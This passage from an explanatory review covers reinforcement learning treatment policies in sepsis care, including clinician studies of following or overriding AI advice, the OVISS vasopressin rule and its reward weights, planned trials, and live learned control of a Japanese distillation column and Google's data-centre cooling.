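High ratings show that physicians find a policy's advice acceptable on paper, but not that patients would do better, because no patient received the advice. The comparison may also be unfair to the doctors who treated the patients. A doctor who gave an unusual dose after examining the patient may look careless to someone who sees only the records, whereas a policy that follows guidelines will look sensible. Tao and colleagues used the ratings only to test the finished policy, but a reward could be learned from such ratings, and collecting a few hundred of them was evidently feasible.

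### Ignoring, trusting or negotiating

Doctors who only score a recommendation do not have to decide what to do with it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatments with the help of a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Fifteen were senior physicians, three were physicians in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, non-physicians who also make treatment decisions.

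Each clinician thought aloud while treating four patients from real records. They had no AI advice for the first patient but saw a recommendation for each of the others, first as plain text, then with a chart of the measurements behind it, and finally with a chart of alternative treatments. The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with common practice.

Clinicians chose the same changes in both fluids and vasopressors as the AI about 42 per cent of the time when they saw its advice, against 33 per cent when they didn't. Agreement with the senior physicians' usual choice fell from 63 to 50 per cent. The advice may therefore have drawn people away from standard treatment without bringing them to the AI's own recommendation, though with so few decisions neither change was statistically significant. The recordings showed four ways of using the advice:

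| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected or delayed others, and ignored it in 18 of 36 decisions |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted it completely in 3 of 9 decisions and otherwise set it aside |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

A typical negotiator agreed with the AI that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Others accepted the AI's choice of drug but set the dose themselves. Seniority did not seem to matter much, as both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians.

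Treating each override as a preference, as *Learning from Disagreement* proposes, can confuse a disagreement about timing with a disagreement about treatment. A clinician who gives fluids now and plans a vasopressor for later has neither accepted nor rejected a recommendation to give both. A log that records only whether the doses matched would count this as a rejection, and the fitted reward would penalise a treatment the clinician thought was right but too early. A better log would record the drug, dose and timing separately.

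Some objections concerned how the designers had set up the problem. One of the policy's fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Others would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they would normally check its effect after one or two. Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see whether blood pressure responds to extra fluid. The policy's inputs and its 25 actions included no such test.

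Explanations made the clinicians rate the AI as more useful but did not noticeably change how often they followed it. The clinicians rated cases as harder when they saw the alternative treatments than when they had no AI.

### Can doctors catch unsafe advice?

Most plans for live use rely on a doctor to stop bad recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this safeguard with 38 physicians in a mock intensive care room, with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the "AI" advice. Each physician saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with advice to give far too much or too little of a drug. The physicians then said whether they would stop the treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

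Physicians would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 per cent if it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. In some of the unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, but succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

The results are encouraging about gross errors, but the unsafe doses were extreme, and doctors would presumably miss subtler mistakes more often. Eye tracking of 19 physicians also showed that they looked longer at unsafe advice but paid no extra attention to the explanations and did not check the advice against the patient's chart or monitor.

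Because doctors stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations, a program that treated every override as a warning of danger would learn to avoid many safe treatments. Suppose one recommendation in twenty is unsafe. Out of 1,000 recommendations, doctors would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten overrides would be of safe advice. Many of these overrides could still reflect a reasonable preference for another dose.

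According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, the AI Clinician's developers also added a penalty to the reward for each breach of a set of safety rules, and the retrained policy did better on the safety scenarios they considered. The expert knowledge here took the form of rules, like the chiller operators' warnings, rather than ratings used to fit a reward.

### When to start vasopressin

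The most prominent recent sepsis policy covers a narrower decision, when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors normally start with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin as a second drug, but guidelines are vague about when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting.

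The researchers wrote the reward by hand, combining death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose, each with a fixed weight. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians appraise such studies, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report that death subtracts 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine adds 1. They object that nobody derived these weights from data and that small rewards can add up over many hours. Leaving aside discounting and the other terms, twenty hourly reductions would offset the penalty for a death.

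Kalimouttou and colleagues then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for the doctors. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower (95 per cent interval, 9 to 27 per cent).

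This is much stronger outside validation than most sepsis policies have had. It is still an analysis of past records, and doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching their patients more closely. The researchers calculate that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and survival by a ratio of about 1.46. Close monitoring might well have an effect that large. Murray and colleagues add that combined results from randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs suggest a reduction in deaths of only about 5 per cent, and that this figure is uncertain.

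The result also depended on the goal. The association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every part of the reward the same weight, or when they used two-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds of death were only 9 per cent lower, and the interval included no effect. Equal weights make death count for less, so the equal-weights test doesn't show what would happen if death counted for more. Murray and colleagues recommend testing a reward in which the smaller terms can never outweigh a death. Another option would be to fit the weights to clinicians' comparisons of whole patient courses.

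Even if the benefit is real, it may come from starting vasopressin earlier and not from the rule's judgement about individual patients. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* gives this interpretation from Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician. In her view, OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians, but it supports the earlier use of vasopressin that guidelines already favour. (The headline's "reduced" is too strong for a study that found an association.)

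OVISS can't settle the matter, because the simple rules it used for comparison all start vasopressin late. One starts it only when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7, for example, which is nearly twice the typical dose at which doctors started the drug. Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold. One result slightly favours the learned rule. As a check on their method, Kalimouttou and colleagues looked at starting vasopressin in everybody two hours after the onset of shock, and found no link with lower mortality. The estimate was imprecise, but it suggests that starting everyone earlier may not be the full explanation.

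### Trials in hospitals

Two randomised trials compare earlier and later use of vasopressin without using an algorithm. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches between recommending vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and at 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* lists a trial planned for 300 patients, in which an alert prompts doctors to start the drug at a lower or a higher dose of norepinephrine. If early treatment gives better results, that would support the general direction of the OVISS rule, but a hospital could get the benefit with a simple dose threshold.

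The AI Clinician's developers planned to bring it to the bedside gradually. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "passive evaluation" in working hospitals, in which the researchers showed the policy's advice on recent patients to off-duty doctors. The next stage, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the policy in real time beside patients in four British intensive care units, with 64 participants, to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. The registry entry gives a planned completion date of June 2023 but was last updated in February of that year, and no results seem to have appeared.

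*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, calls the lack of prospective randomised trials a major barrier to the use of such policies. New work is still largely retrospective. For instance, Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained and checked a steroid-dosing policy on two databases of past patients in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (August 2026). The OVISS researchers plan to introduce their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

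### Live control in plants and buildings

A reinforcement learning algorithm already controls a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a chemical plant in Japan. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, formerly part of the chemical company JSR, and the algorithm comes from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems. Experienced operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked.

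Engineers set the goal in ordinary process terms: keep the product within its quality standard, keep the liquid at a suitable level, and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa tried the algorithm on a training rig in 2019 and on a simulated plant in 2020. The algorithm then controlled the real column for 35 days in January and February 2022. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the companies announced that the plant would adopt the system permanently. They reported stable quality and 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control. The operators had previously run the column by hand, so they presumably had a well-practised way to take over if something went wrong.

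The companies' announcements don't give the reward formula, and the comparison with manual control was not randomised. But nearly a year of operation, through large changes in outdoor temperature, is much better evidence that a controller works than a simulation. The algorithm had to outperform the operators, but nothing in the announcements suggests that their ratings helped define its goal.

Google took a similar path in cooling its data centres. In 2016 a learned system only gave advice, and operators decided whether to follow it. By 2018 a new version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it looked for the settings that would use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction against the operators' limits, and the operators could switch the AI off at any time and return to the usual rules. Google reported energy savings of about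 30 per cent after some months.

Google and its AI company DeepMind later worked with Trane Technologies, which makes building cooling systems, on live experiments at two commercial sites. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. Here too, engineers defined the goal as low energy use within limits on how the equipment could run.

None of these live systems uses a reward learned from expert ratings, and no other live system in medicine, process control or building control appears to use one. The office building in Singapore, where occupants' votes changed the temperature target, comes closest.

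How a policy reaches live use depends heavily on how quickly a mistake shows and whether anyone can undo it. A plant can test a batch of product within hours, and an engineer can return a valve to manual control. A building manager can alternate the old and new controllers on the same equipment and compare the energy bills after a few weeks. The hospital in British Columbia could start by using its new chiller settings for only six hours a day.

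Doctors can also stop following a policy, but they can't give the same patient both treatments and compare the results, so they need to compare large groups. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die and that a policy really lowers the odds of death by 19 per cent, as the OVISS association would suggest. The death rate would then fall to about 35 per cent. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 1,500 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. It would need many more to detect a smaller benefit, such as the one that better-chosen reward weights might add to an already good policy.
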